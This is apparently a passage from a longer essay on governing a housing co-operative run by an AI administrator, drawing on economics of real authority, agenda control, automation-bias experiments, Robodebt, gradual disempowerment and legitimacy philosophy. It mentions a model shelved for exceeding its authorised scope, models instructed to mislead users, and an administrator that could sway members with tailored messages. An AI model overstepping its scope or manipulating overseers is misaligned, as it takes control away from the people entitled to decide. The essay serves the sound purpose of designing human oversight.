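Even perfect evidence of acceptance would not settle whether the co-operative has a right to decide. Waldman and Martin's result on errors illustrates this, because a human overseer can reassure people without correcting anything. Abiri cites another example, a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, where following legal forms raised the perceived legitimacy of policies that included online censorship. The co-operative's appeals court may also get lower ratings for doing its job, for instance if it rules for a household that everyone dislikes. Surveys are still useful for finding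 out whether members know the court exists, or trust it enough to use it.

One possible measure of what a human-only body adds is the number of decisions it changes. A "Who Governs" dashboard from MIT Media Lab lists 16 decided rounds, one window for human participation and no changed outcomes. These figures are almost no evidence of what people would do if they took part, because the 12 rounds listed individually had no human participants, and their topics, such as how to schedule maintenance, look like sample questions.

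The co-operative would face a similar puzzle if its appeals court heard 60 cases in a year and changed none of the administrator's decisions. The administrator might have been right every time, or the judges might have stopped checking. An auditor could find out by secretly adding ten invented appeals to the court's list, each with a serious mistake in the file, and counting how many the judges catch.

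## How an administrator can gain control while the rules stay the same

An appeals court can go a year without changing anything and still have every power the charter gives it. The same could happen across the whole co-operative, with members voting on every large loan and the panel signing every eviction, while the AI administrator settles almost everything because it knows the facts, writes the proposals and does the work. If so, a list of reserved decisions protects the members' right to decide but gives them little control over the outcome.

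In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber raised this objection about human officials. He compared a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert. He thought the comparison held even when the ruler was a whole people that could hold referendums and dismiss its officials. The co-operative's members have roughly the same powers. Officials also increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. One of Weber's examples was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees against serfdom had little effect because his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

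Weber noticed some exceptions. Businesses often know more about their own trade than the officials who regulate them. A king who governs with a parliament may also have more influence over his administration than an absolute monarch, because public criticism tells him things his officials leave out. Rulers are therefore weakest when their officials are their only source of information.

### Knowing the facts

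The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, turned Weber's idea into a model. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A principal has the right to decide, and an agent works for her. Each tries to find out what the possible projects are worth, and some projects are bad enough that neither would choose one blindly. There are three possible outcomes:

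1. The principal learns the facts, with probability *E*, and chooses the project she likes best.
2. The principal doesn't learn the facts but the agent does, with probability *e*. He recommends the project he likes best and she approves it.
3. Neither learns the facts, and nothing happens.

The agent's recommendation therefore settles a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of the decisions. If the co-operative's members learn the facts in 10% of reserved cases (*E*) and the administrator learns them in 95% (*e*), the administrator's recommendation settles 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of those cases, even though the members sign every approval. The members choose for themselves in 10% of cases, and in the remaining 4.5% nobody knows enough to act.

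This can happen even when members are diligent and sceptical. In the model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's favourite project because, on average, it is better for her than a blind choice or no project at all. How much she loses depends on how often the two want the same thing. If the administrator's favourite option is also the members' favourite 80% of the time, its recommendation leads them to choose differently than they otherwise would have in about 17% of all reserved cases. The administrator's favourites may differ from the members' even if it has no selfish motives, for example because its supplier built it to keep repair costs low or to recommend the supplier's other products.

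The better informed an administrator is, the less reason members have to check it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, treating the members as the principal and the administrator as the agent, the members' gain from learning the facts is (1 − *ae*) times the value at stake. Here *a* measures how well the administrator's preferred option serves the members, and *e* is the probability that the administrator knows the facts. If *a* is 80%, the gain is 60% of the value at stake when the administrator knows the facts half the time, but only 24% when it knows them 95% of the time. Members would sensibly check the second administrator less, so they would be out of practice when it made a serious mistake.

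Overload and urgency also move real authority to the agent. A panel learns less about each file when it has 50 to review instead of six, and it will look only briefly if it must answer by Friday. Having many principals can have the same effect, because each gains little from studying a decision. If 400 households share the benefit of a better decision equally, a member who spends an evening reading the papers gets only 1/400 of it.

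DAOs show how few people may end up deciding. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias et al., 2023) examines Compound and Uniswap, two financial services on Ethereum whose token-holders vote on changes. Ten voters held about 58% of the voting power in Compound and 45% in Uniswap. On average, fewer than three voters were enough to supply half the votes on a Compound proposal. Some of this concentration comes from giving votes to tokens instead of people, which the co-operative doesn't do. But 30 households at a March meeting are also a small group deciding for everyone else.

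A large membership helps when members can notice a problem with almost no effort. If each of 400 households independently has a 1% chance of spotting the flaw in a proposal, the chance that at least one does is about 98%, though that household then has to tell the others. A member knows without any research whether the administrator has fixed her window, so a public page where residents can dispute repair records might achieve more than a longer annual report.

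Aghion and Tirole think some loss of control is good for a firm, because an agent whom the principal often overrules stops looking for good projects. The co-operative's administrator is software, so being overruled doesn't reduce its effort, although its supplier might put less work into it. The co-operative can therefore overrule its administrator more freely than a company can overrule a manager.

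Approving the agent's proposals also stops making sense if some of them might do real harm. Aghion and Tirole note that the principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful projects with evidence she can verify. The panel could follow this rule for evictions and refuse any recommendation, however sure it sounds, unless the administrator has produced documents showing that the arrears are real and that no benefit payment is late.

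### Writing the proposal

Members who know all the facts can still lose control if someone else decides what they vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies votes in which one official makes the only proposal and voters accept or reject it.

Suppose the co-operative spends £20 per household a month on maintenance. The median member wants to spend £50, with as many members wanting less as wanting more. The administrator wants £90. It makes a single proposal, members vote yes or no, and spending stays at £20 if they refuse.

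The administrator can get £80. For the median member, £80 is as far from £50 as £20 is, so she is just willing to accept it. Everyone who wants to spend more than she does prefers £80 to £20, so the proposal passes. A proposal of £90 would fail. If any member could propose an amendment, somebody could propose £50, which would beat every other figure. The administrator would then get £30 less, even though it kept all its powers.

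For this result, Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote in which everyone takes part, a proposer who knows what the voters want, and a fallback that the proposer can't change. They also assume that each voter has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are above or below it. The figure of £80 also requires that members mind overspending as much as underspending, and that a member with no preference between the proposal and the fallback votes yes. If every member minded overspending twice as much as underspending, the administrator could get only £65. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer wants the largest possible budget, but one who wanted only £90 would act the same way here, because the members' limit is lower.

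The outcome also depends heavily on what happens if members refuse:

| Spending if members vote no | Spending the administrator can get |
|---|---|
| £0 | £90 |
| £20 | £80 |
| £40 | £60 |
| £50 | £50 |

Members are most vulnerable when refusal would leave them with nothing. Romer and Rosenthal therefore conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can spend some money without asking them. Reserving more of a decision to members can thus give them less control over it. Under a charter that reserved the whole maintenance budget to members, with no spending if they refused, spending would end at £90. Under one that let the administrator spend £40 without a vote, it would end at £60, much closer to what the median member wants.

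Votes on school budgets in Oregon provide real-world evidence. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its budget could be left with very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of rejection. Because the study compares two periods, other changes may have contributed, but the model predicts this effect.

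Voters are easier to lead when they are unsure what a proposal would do. Lupia (1992) showed that if one body also controls the agenda, these voters may have to choose between the present arrangement and that body's favourite policy, even if neither is close to what any voter wants. In the co-operative, if members can't tell what £90 would buy, the administrator may have no reason to stop at £80.

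A series of votes can be worse still. Suppose three equal blocks receive £30,000 each for improvements, and the administrator would prefer to spend the money on its own control room. It holds three votes:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £0 |
| After vote 1 | £35,000 | £35,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| After vote 2 | £40,000 | £0 | £5,000 | £45,000 |
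| After vote 3 | £0 | £5,000 | £10,000 | £75,000 |

Each proposal passes because two of the three blocks gain from it, yet the three blocks' combined total falls from £90,000 to £15,000. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a proposer who can keep making new offers gets its favourite outcome even when voters think ahead, provided their preferences meet a condition that often holds when the question is how to divide something. The charter should therefore limit how often the administrator can reopen the same budget, as well as letting members amend it.

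### How well people check automated advice

Both of the main models assume that people reason well about what they don't know. Experiments suggest that people who review automated advice often reason less well than the models assume.

Governments nevertheless rely heavily on such review. A 2022 survey of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight required. It also warned that the promise of oversight can make faulty systems look acceptable. Still, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as "quickly becoming the default answer" in American policy on government AI.

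*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in a supposed AI system, not how often a real one goes wrong. Still, the co-operative's panel is unlikely to be more expert about arrears than these radiologists were about mammograms.

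Trials with real models suggest the same. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions it had low confidence in, where human judgement ought to help most. They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers instructed some of the models to argue for the wrong answer every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, these models persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for models that were always right. Without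 this feedback, the models that were always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that were always right.

This finding is worrying for the panel, which rarely gets feedback. If it evicts a family, it never learns whether they would have caught up with the rent. If it refuses an eviction and the arrears grow, it can see its mistake. The panel therefore sees more of its mistaken refusals than its mistaken evictions, and may learn to refuse less often.

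Not all the evidence shows excessive trust in machines. In a series of Dutch experiments, participants judged teachers after seeing a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In one of the studies, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The panel might likewise accept a weak case against a household it already dislikes. Jones and colleagues did find more trust in language models than in human advisers (83% against 65%), but the advisers were other participants, not experts.

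*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a chatbot assessed patients before they saw a specialist. The doctors' notes were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, which the other experiments tested. The doctors also examined every patient themselves, whereas a panel may know a household only from its file.

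An administrator also gains influence when disagreeing with it takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct mistakes if doing so took extra work, or if they had favourable attitudes towards AI. A form favours the administrator if it lets a panel member approve an eviction with one tap but requires a page of reasons to refuse it.

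### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system issued decisions for years although every body that could have stopped it still had the power to do so. From 2015, the government's welfare department compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

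This method gives wrong results for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July, when the Australian tax year begins, to December, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits until the end of June. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the tax year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would flag her for claiming benefits while working, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. The automated system processed about that many a week.

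The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, and only parliament could change that. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that debts calculated by averaging had no legal basis. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the rulings helped only the people who had complained. The government did not concede this in court until November 2019. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

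Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and officials chose the method and defended it after they had reason to know it was flawed, so the case is poor evidence that software takes control from people. But automation removed the staff who would have noticed the errors, and it produced mistakes far faster than a tribunal could correct them one by one. In the co-operative, a ruling that one fine was unlawful should therefore suspend every other fine the administrator calculated in the same way.

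### Losing the ability to take over

People who stop doing a job get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that endoscopists at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their centres introduced an AI system that highlights such growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so different patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. However, the doctors were all experienced, and the change took months.

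As Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, the supplier gains bargaining power when the co-operative's committee loses its skills. Suppose the committee could at first run the estate itself for £30 per household a month. The supplier then can't charge much more than £30 for equally good work, because members would refuse. After nine years without practice, the committee would have to hire an outside firm at £70, so the supplier can raise its price to nearly that. The charter hasn't changed and members can still vote no, but doing so would now cost each household £70 a month instead of £30.

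Getting the records back solves only part of this problem. The supplier can hand over ten years of repair orders, but not everything its system has learned from them, such as which boiler fails in a cold spell or which plumber exaggerates. A new administrator would need a winter or two to catch up. The contract could require the current administrator to keep a plain-language handbook of this knowledge, and the committee could test the handbook by using it.

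Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks must keep them reasonably content, whatever its constitution says. If AI systems did most of this work, elections and laws could continue while governments and companies had less reason to serve people. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the law. All of this could happen without any AI system planning it or breaking a rule.

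Critics reply that people could use AI to protect themselves. If each system reliably does what its user wants, citizens can ask it to watch over their interests and warn them, and voters and owners can use the powers they still have. Kulveit and colleagues think competition could undermine this protection, because a company or state that held back to keep people in charge might lose to one that didn't. Critics also point out that the argument is hard to test, since it describes a slow drift without specifying how fast it would go or what evidence would count against it.

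The argument is weaker for one co-operative than for a whole society, because a co-operative that regrets its choice can appeal to outside courts and hire people from elsewhere. But there have to be experienced people to hire. If every estate in the city had used an AI administrator for 20 years, there might be no one left who had managed a building, and each estate's choice would have left the others with a worse fallback.

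An administrator can gain control in all these ways while obeying its charter. Systems that disobey are a further problem. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

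**Independent staff** give members a second source of information, as public criticism did for Weber's constitutional king. If an adviser raised the share of reserved cases in which members know the facts from 10% to 50%, the share settled by the administrator's recommendation would fall from 85.5% to 47.5%. At £40,000 a year, an adviser would cost each household £100, so the co-operative might share one with other estates. The case for this remedy rests more on the model than on trials with AI administrators. The remedy fails if the adviser relies on the administrator's summaries.

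The evidence is better on how the panel and its adviser should use their information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises experiments in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations reduced over-reliance when people could easily check them, but could otherwise increase it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answer, didn't show the same pattern of being helped only when the model was right. The panel could likewise settle whether the household received proper notice, how much it owes and whether it has offered to pay before reading the administrator's recommendation.

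Allowing rival proposals has strong theoretical support, since open amendment lowers the outcome from £80 to £50 in Romer and Rosenthal's example. The Oregon evidence supports a related but different remedy, making refusal less painful. The co-operative should probably use both. It could continue last year's budget, adjusted for prices, whenever members vote no, and let any 20 households put their own figure on the ballot. However, if members could amend everything at once, majorities might keep replacing one budget with another, so members should decide the total before they divide it.

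**Random audits** have the best field evidence, although it concerns human officials. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to attend meetings about the project had little effect on average. The threat of punishment can deter officials but not software, so the supplier should lose part of its fee for each serious error an auditor finds. Audits could also give the panel the kind of feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants resist bad advice, if auditors told the panel within days which of its decisions were mistaken.

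**Expiry dates** have the weakest case of the five when used alone. They force members to decide whether to renew the administrator's appointment, but they can also leave members worse off if they refuse. If the appointment ends on 31 March and the fallback committee can't run the heating on 1 April, the supplier can demand almost any terms in the last week of March.

**Rehearsed human operation** keeps the committee able to take over. Evidence from aviation suggests what to practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation in stages. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising when an instrument had failed. During its weekend without the administrator, the committee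 should therefore not only get a boiler repaired but also choose between two families for a flat and find an error that the auditor has hidden in the accounts.

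## Is rule by a machine wrong even when members agree to it?

Suppose all these protections work. The members appointed the AI administrator after a proper debate, the committee can run the estate without it, and the panel reads its files carefully. The administrator has just refused a member a larger flat. She agrees that the vote was fair, that she could appeal and that the refusal was probably correct. She still thinks nobody should have to accept such a decision from a machine.

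If she is right, better voting rules and longer lists of decisions reserved to humans won't help, because she isn't objecting to how the co-operative set things up. Philosophers have defended views like hers on several grounds, but most were writing about governments, and an argument that is sound for a state may fail for an organisation people choose to join.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

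John Danaher gives the best-known argument in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He defines algocracy as a system in which algorithms structure and limit the part people play in decisions. A tax office where software picks the people to audit is partly algocratic, even if an official signs every letter. Danaher's main worry is opacity, meaning that people can't understand the grounds for the decisions. He treats this as separate from privacy, because a system could collect data with everyone's permission and still be incomprehensible.

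He modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. As Danaher sets it out, the case for epistocracy is tempting:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at telling which these are.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.

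Estlund rejects the conclusion. On his view, knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule, because people can reasonably refuse to accept a decision that nobody can justify to them in terms they understand. Danaher noticed that people may favour software for the same reason as they might favour experts, and that software can be even harder to understand. His own argument is short:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
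2. The more an institution relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on these systems therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has room. The workers know that the purpose is to save space, but none of them could find a kettle without the software. He fears that public decisions could become just as hard for people to follow. He thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, as well as know its general purpose. Like Stone and Mittelstadt, he thinks that secrecy and the difficulty of tracing a model's workings often prevent this. He adds that each new program depends on many others, which makes the whole system even harder to understand.

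The first premise is much easier to defend for a state than for a voluntary association. A novice can join a convent knowing that the abbess gives orders without explaining them, and few people would say she has no right to assign the cooking for that reason. The co-operative is somewhere between a convent and a state, since the tenant can't easily leave. Its members need to understand enough to decide whether to keep the administrator and when to overrule it, but they don't need to be able to trace every allocation.

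Danaher considers two responses to the threat and doubts both. The first is resistance, or refusing to use such systems. He thinks they are already too widespread and too well hidden for this to work everywhere, and that giving them up would often be wrong anyway. Software can find patterns of tax evasion that an understaffed office would miss, and it might also be fairer. Danaher cites Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although he adds that programmers can build in their own biases. Resistance is practical for the 400 households, who can vote for a committee instead, but if the committee favoured its friends, the disabled couple would have good reason to want the software back.

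The second response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and helping people to keep up with them. Danaher examines four ways of doing this:

- People could review the system's decisions. But some systems are beyond any reviewer, and where only experts can follow them, the experts become the new elite.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking. Modest improvements would not let anyone follow a calculation with billions of parts.
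- Citizens could record what officials do, as officials record citizens. This gives them more data but no better understanding of it.
- Everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the other systems. Someone else would have to build the assistants, and people might just defer to them. In the human-computer chess teams that Danaher discusses, strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often.

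Danaher concludes that some mixture of review and enhancement is the best hope, but he isn't optimistic about it. His objection to review seems too quick, because relying on an expert for an explanation is different from being ruled by one. The co-operative's lottery panel can choose an adviser, hear a second one who disagrees and ignore them both. Danaher replies that people's present dependence on experts is a compromise that they should escape if they can. That may be so, but expert review can be a regrettable necessity and still be legitimate.

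Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, challenges an earlier step in the argument. He accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties and the public's rights. An official who conceals her reasons may be concealing a bribe, for example, or denying someone the chance to answer a false accusation. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. Volkov therefore thinks that the usual standards apply less strongly to them and that critics of algocracy need a new basis for their case.

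A lottery supports the first half of this reply. If the co-operative drew lots for a flat, nobody could give a reason why one family won over another, but the losers would have no grounds for complaint as long as they had agreed to the draw and could check that it was not rigged. So a decision can have no reason that anyone could understand and still wrong nobody.

The second half is less convincing, because the co-operative has duties even if its software has none. If it owes a household a hearing before evicting it, it can't escape that duty by having software make the decision. Volkov's point would matter more if an algorithm governed with no people behind it, but this one acts for a co-operative of 400 households.

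### What members are owed by way of explanation

The losers of the lottery could accept it because they could check it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar builds a general argument on people's need to check how others govern them:

1. Good results aren't enough to justify governing people. Whoever governs must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern.
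2. The people who authorise someone to govern must be able to find out whether that person meets both conditions.
3. They can't find out unless those who govern can explain their decisions.
4. Those who govern therefore owe explanations to the people who authorise them.

Lazar defends the second premise with an example. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables, and a computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up a crisp packet. She is a constable, but neither of you can show it. Lazar thinks the town tried and failed to give her authority. By the same reasoning, an order to clear the stairwell should cite the house rule behind it and the vote that gave the administrator its job.

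On this account, the co-operative owes explanations mainly to its members as a body, and secondarily to the person a decision affects. It doesn't have to explain every repair, but it must be able to explain any one on request, in terms a reasonably competent member can follow. This also deals with the worry that people will cheat a system once they know how it works. If the administrator looks for illegal subletting, the co-operative can explain the administrator's method to the elected panel in confidence.

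Most of what Lazar wants explained has little to do with the inside of a model. Members should be able to learn which rule the system applied, what evidence it used and who set it up. Robodebt, for instance, applied a rule that it should not have applied. Members should also be able to test whether the system treats like cases alike. The co-operative could rerun the contest for the ground-floor flat with only the family's surname changed, and then with a trivial change, such as the hour at which the couple applied. If either change reversed the result, members would know that the system had failed the test, without having to understand the mathematics.

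One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works over one whose action doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because researchers can test drugs in trials and doctors usually want what their patients want. The objection therefore has some force for decisions about boiler repairs, since anyone can tell whether the heating came back on, but little for decisions about evictions, which nobody can test in the same way.

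An AI administrator can easily produce reasons. Asked about the ground-floor flat, it might write a clear and courteous paragraph about the stairs and the couple's health. Lazar distinguishes justifying a decision, which means showing that it was acceptable, from explaining how it came about, and whether the paragraph fulfils the duty depends on this distinction. A language model can write a good justification for almost anything, including a decision that it reached on other grounds. Lazar welcomes Anthropic's publication of its principles for Claude but says that how the model applies them remains opaque.

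The paragraph about the stairs is therefore a claim that the co-operative has to check. If the couple's health decided the matter, the result should change when the file says they are in good health. Reasons that repeatedly pass such tests are decent evidence of how the administrator decides. But such reasons don't fulfil the duty on their own, because it falls on the co-operative. A named person has to stand by the explanation and correct it if it turns out to be false.

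Tests like this raise the problem of experts again. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that transparency and explanations of what would have changed a result both promise to empower individuals, but can leave citizens dependent on others. She prefers explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power. The co-operative might, for example, publish figures on how often tenants and owners get the flats they apply for, which any member could read and argue about.

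Lazar has one further argument that doesn't depend on mistakes or abuse. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices knowing why they are right. Likewise, a community that follows a system it doesn't understand is less self-governing. This seems correct but, as Lazar says, it is a matter of degree. Members might be more willing to give up some self-government over the laundry rota than over who may live on the estate.

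Lazar's argument, unlike Danaher's, applies almost fully to the co-operative. He holds that any power over people needs justifying, and that the standards for justifying it are strict when someone governs others and the stakes are high. A co-operative also depends more on its members' authorisation than a state does, so it has more to lose if they can't tell what they have authorised.

### Evidence for one job and permission for another

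In *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that a policy can become legitimate in two ways, or by a mixture of them. It can be a good policy that people believe in for sound reasons, or people can choose it by a democratic process. The stronger the evidence that a policy is good, the less it needs the support of a vote. Both ways require people to think for themselves for their support to count, and algorithmic systems can interfere with that.

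The first case Rubel and colleagues discuss is PredPol, a program that draws red boxes on a city map where it predicts crime. In July 2011, while police in Santa Cruz were trying it out, burglaries there were 27% lower than a year earlier. Rubel and colleagues note that one month in one city proves little, and that a trial of a similar system found no significant effect on crime. They are more troubled by what police did with the program. Some officers stayed inside the boxes, questioned people there and answered emergencies elsewhere more slowly. Los Angeles sent helicopters to the boxes. The limited evidence concerned property crime, but it was treated as evidence for quite different kinds of policing, so citizens could not judge what they were being asked to support.

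The co-operative could easily make this mistake. After two years in which the administrator gets boilers repaired quickly and cheaply, someone proposes that it should also assess which households are likely to fall into arrears. Members vote yes because "it has worked so well". They vote freely and the praise is deserved, but they have no evidence that it can do the new job well. A motion to widen the administrator's remit should therefore include results from the new task.

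The second case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people downloaded a personality app, which also collected data from their Facebook friends, perhaps 87 million people in all. The firm used the data to aim political messages at people based on their psychological profiles. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much this affected elections, but they argue that a vote confers legitimacy only if the voters' reasoning is their own. An administrator with ten years of records on every household could write 400 different messages before the March renewal, reminding one member of her quick repair and hinting to another that a committee would be slower. The charter should forbid such tailored messages and require one statement for everyone.

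These cases show how an agreement can look sound when it isn't, which matters for clubs and co-operatives as much as for states. They don't show that a machine may never rule people who have agreed to it.

### Whose decision is an eviction?

Another objection grants that members can understand and check everything. It holds that certain acts count as a community's own only if the right kind of person performs them. The legal theorists Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel developed it against private prisons and mercenaries. Critics of private prisons usually say that they are cruel or badly run. By contrast, the argument of Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, would apply even to an excellent one:

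1. Locking someone up is justified as punishment only if it expresses the public's condemnation of a crime.
2. It expresses this only if the person doing it is carrying out the state's decision. Doing what the state ordered isn't enough.
3. A private contractor can do what the state ordered but can't carry out its decision in this sense.
4. A private prison therefore can't punish anyone. It can only confine them.

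A smaller example shows the difference in the second step. If a court orders you to stay at home and your brother happens to lock you in out of jealousy, he has kept you at home, as the court ordered, but he hasn't acted for the court. *Inherently Public Goods* (Dorfman and Harel, 2024) describes public officials as agents who defer to the state's judgements instead of acting on their own.

It is unclear which side of this line an AI system falls on. Unlike a contractor, software has no business to run and no shareholders, and it might follow the state's judgements more closely than many officials do. If deference only means changing what one does whenever the state's judgements change, a reliable system could qualify. But if it means understanding that one is acting for the public and taking responsibility for that, present systems probably don't qualify, and a prison run by AI would have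 the same defect as a private one. The second reading fits the argument better, because Dorfman and Harel say that conformity without commitment is not enough. A state that rents its system from a private supplier also faces the original problem with contractors.

Little of this applies to the co-operative, which cannot punish crimes and needs a court order to evict anyone. The court and its bailiffs use force in the public's name, so this argument is a reason for the state to keep humans in those jobs. Ordering a boiler part expresses nothing, so it doesn't matter who does it.

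Expulsion is a partial exception. Expelling a member tells her that her neighbours will no longer have her as one of them. If no neighbour has considered her case, that message is false, even if 400 households once voted for the system that sent it. Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, add that privatisation cuts the link between decisions and citizens and so weakens citizens' sense of shared responsibility. Members who never have to decide on an eviction may likewise stop feeling responsible for evictions. This is a reason for the elected panel to decide such cases even if the administrator would decide them equally well.

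Chiara Cordelli argues against privatisation on different grounds in *The Privatized State* (2020). Following Kant, she holds that people's rights against one another remain unsettled until a common institution settles them on everyone's behalf. General laws never settle every case, so whoever applies them also has to decide what they leave open. When a private firm does this, citizens are subject to the firm's will instead of a will that represents them all. A contract doesn't fix this, because the firm's judgement is still private even when the state pays for it.

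Cordelli's view is a deep challenge to the case for AI-run organisations, because that case began with Locke. Volokh's (2026) review, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, quotes her account of the opposing view. She says followers of Locke assume that people could in principle meet the demands of justice without any shared institution, so an institution is only a tool for meeting them. People who see institutions as tools will find it natural to replace one with a better tool, but people who agree with Cordelli won't.

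Even so, her argument is about states. The co-operative operates under public law, which already settles who owns the buildings and what a tenancy is, and lets people arrange their affairs by agreement. Her point about filling gaps does carry over. When the administrator decided that an unused door key meant an empty flat, it filled a gap in the members' rule with a rule they had never considered. Reporting such gaps so that members can vote on them, as suggested earlier, makes the rule their own again. This would be much harder for a national welfare office, because it faces thousands of gaps a week and citizens can't meet to vote on them.

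### Living under a superior

The member who was refused a flat may have something simpler in mind, which is that she doesn't want to be beneath anything. Niko Kolodny takes a concern of this kind seriously in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that people have a claim against being another person's inferior, even if the superior is kind. A servant whose master never mistreats him still has something to object to. Applied to the administrator, the argument would run as follows:

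1. A person has a complaint if she stands below someone who has much more power over her than she has in return, unless something offsets the inequality.
2. The administrator can fine a member, refuse her a flat and delay her repairs, and she can do nothing comparable to it.
3. So she has a complaint, unless something offsets this inequality.

The first premise, which is Kolodny's, concerns relations between human beings. A storm has enormous power over a sailor, but no one would call the sailor its social inferior. If the administrator is more like a storm than a master, the argument doesn't apply to it, though it could still apply to the people behind it. Lazar notes in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that relations between a person and a bot have so far been reducible to relations between people, including those who design or deploy the bot, though he thinks generative AI may change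 this. It therefore matters how much power the supplier's staff have over the member. The answer would also change if AI systems came to have a social standing of their own, but there is no settled view about when that would be.

The obvious reply is that members can dismiss the administrator. We don't usually think of an orchestra as the social inferior of a conductor it hired and can sack, even though she tells the players what to do all day. Kolodny allows that limits on a power, freedom to escape it and an equal say over it can all weaken the objection. However, a single member can't dismiss the administrator, though the 400 households together can. Her vote gives her almost no control, but it gives her as much as anyone else has, so the arrangement doesn't place her below her neighbours.

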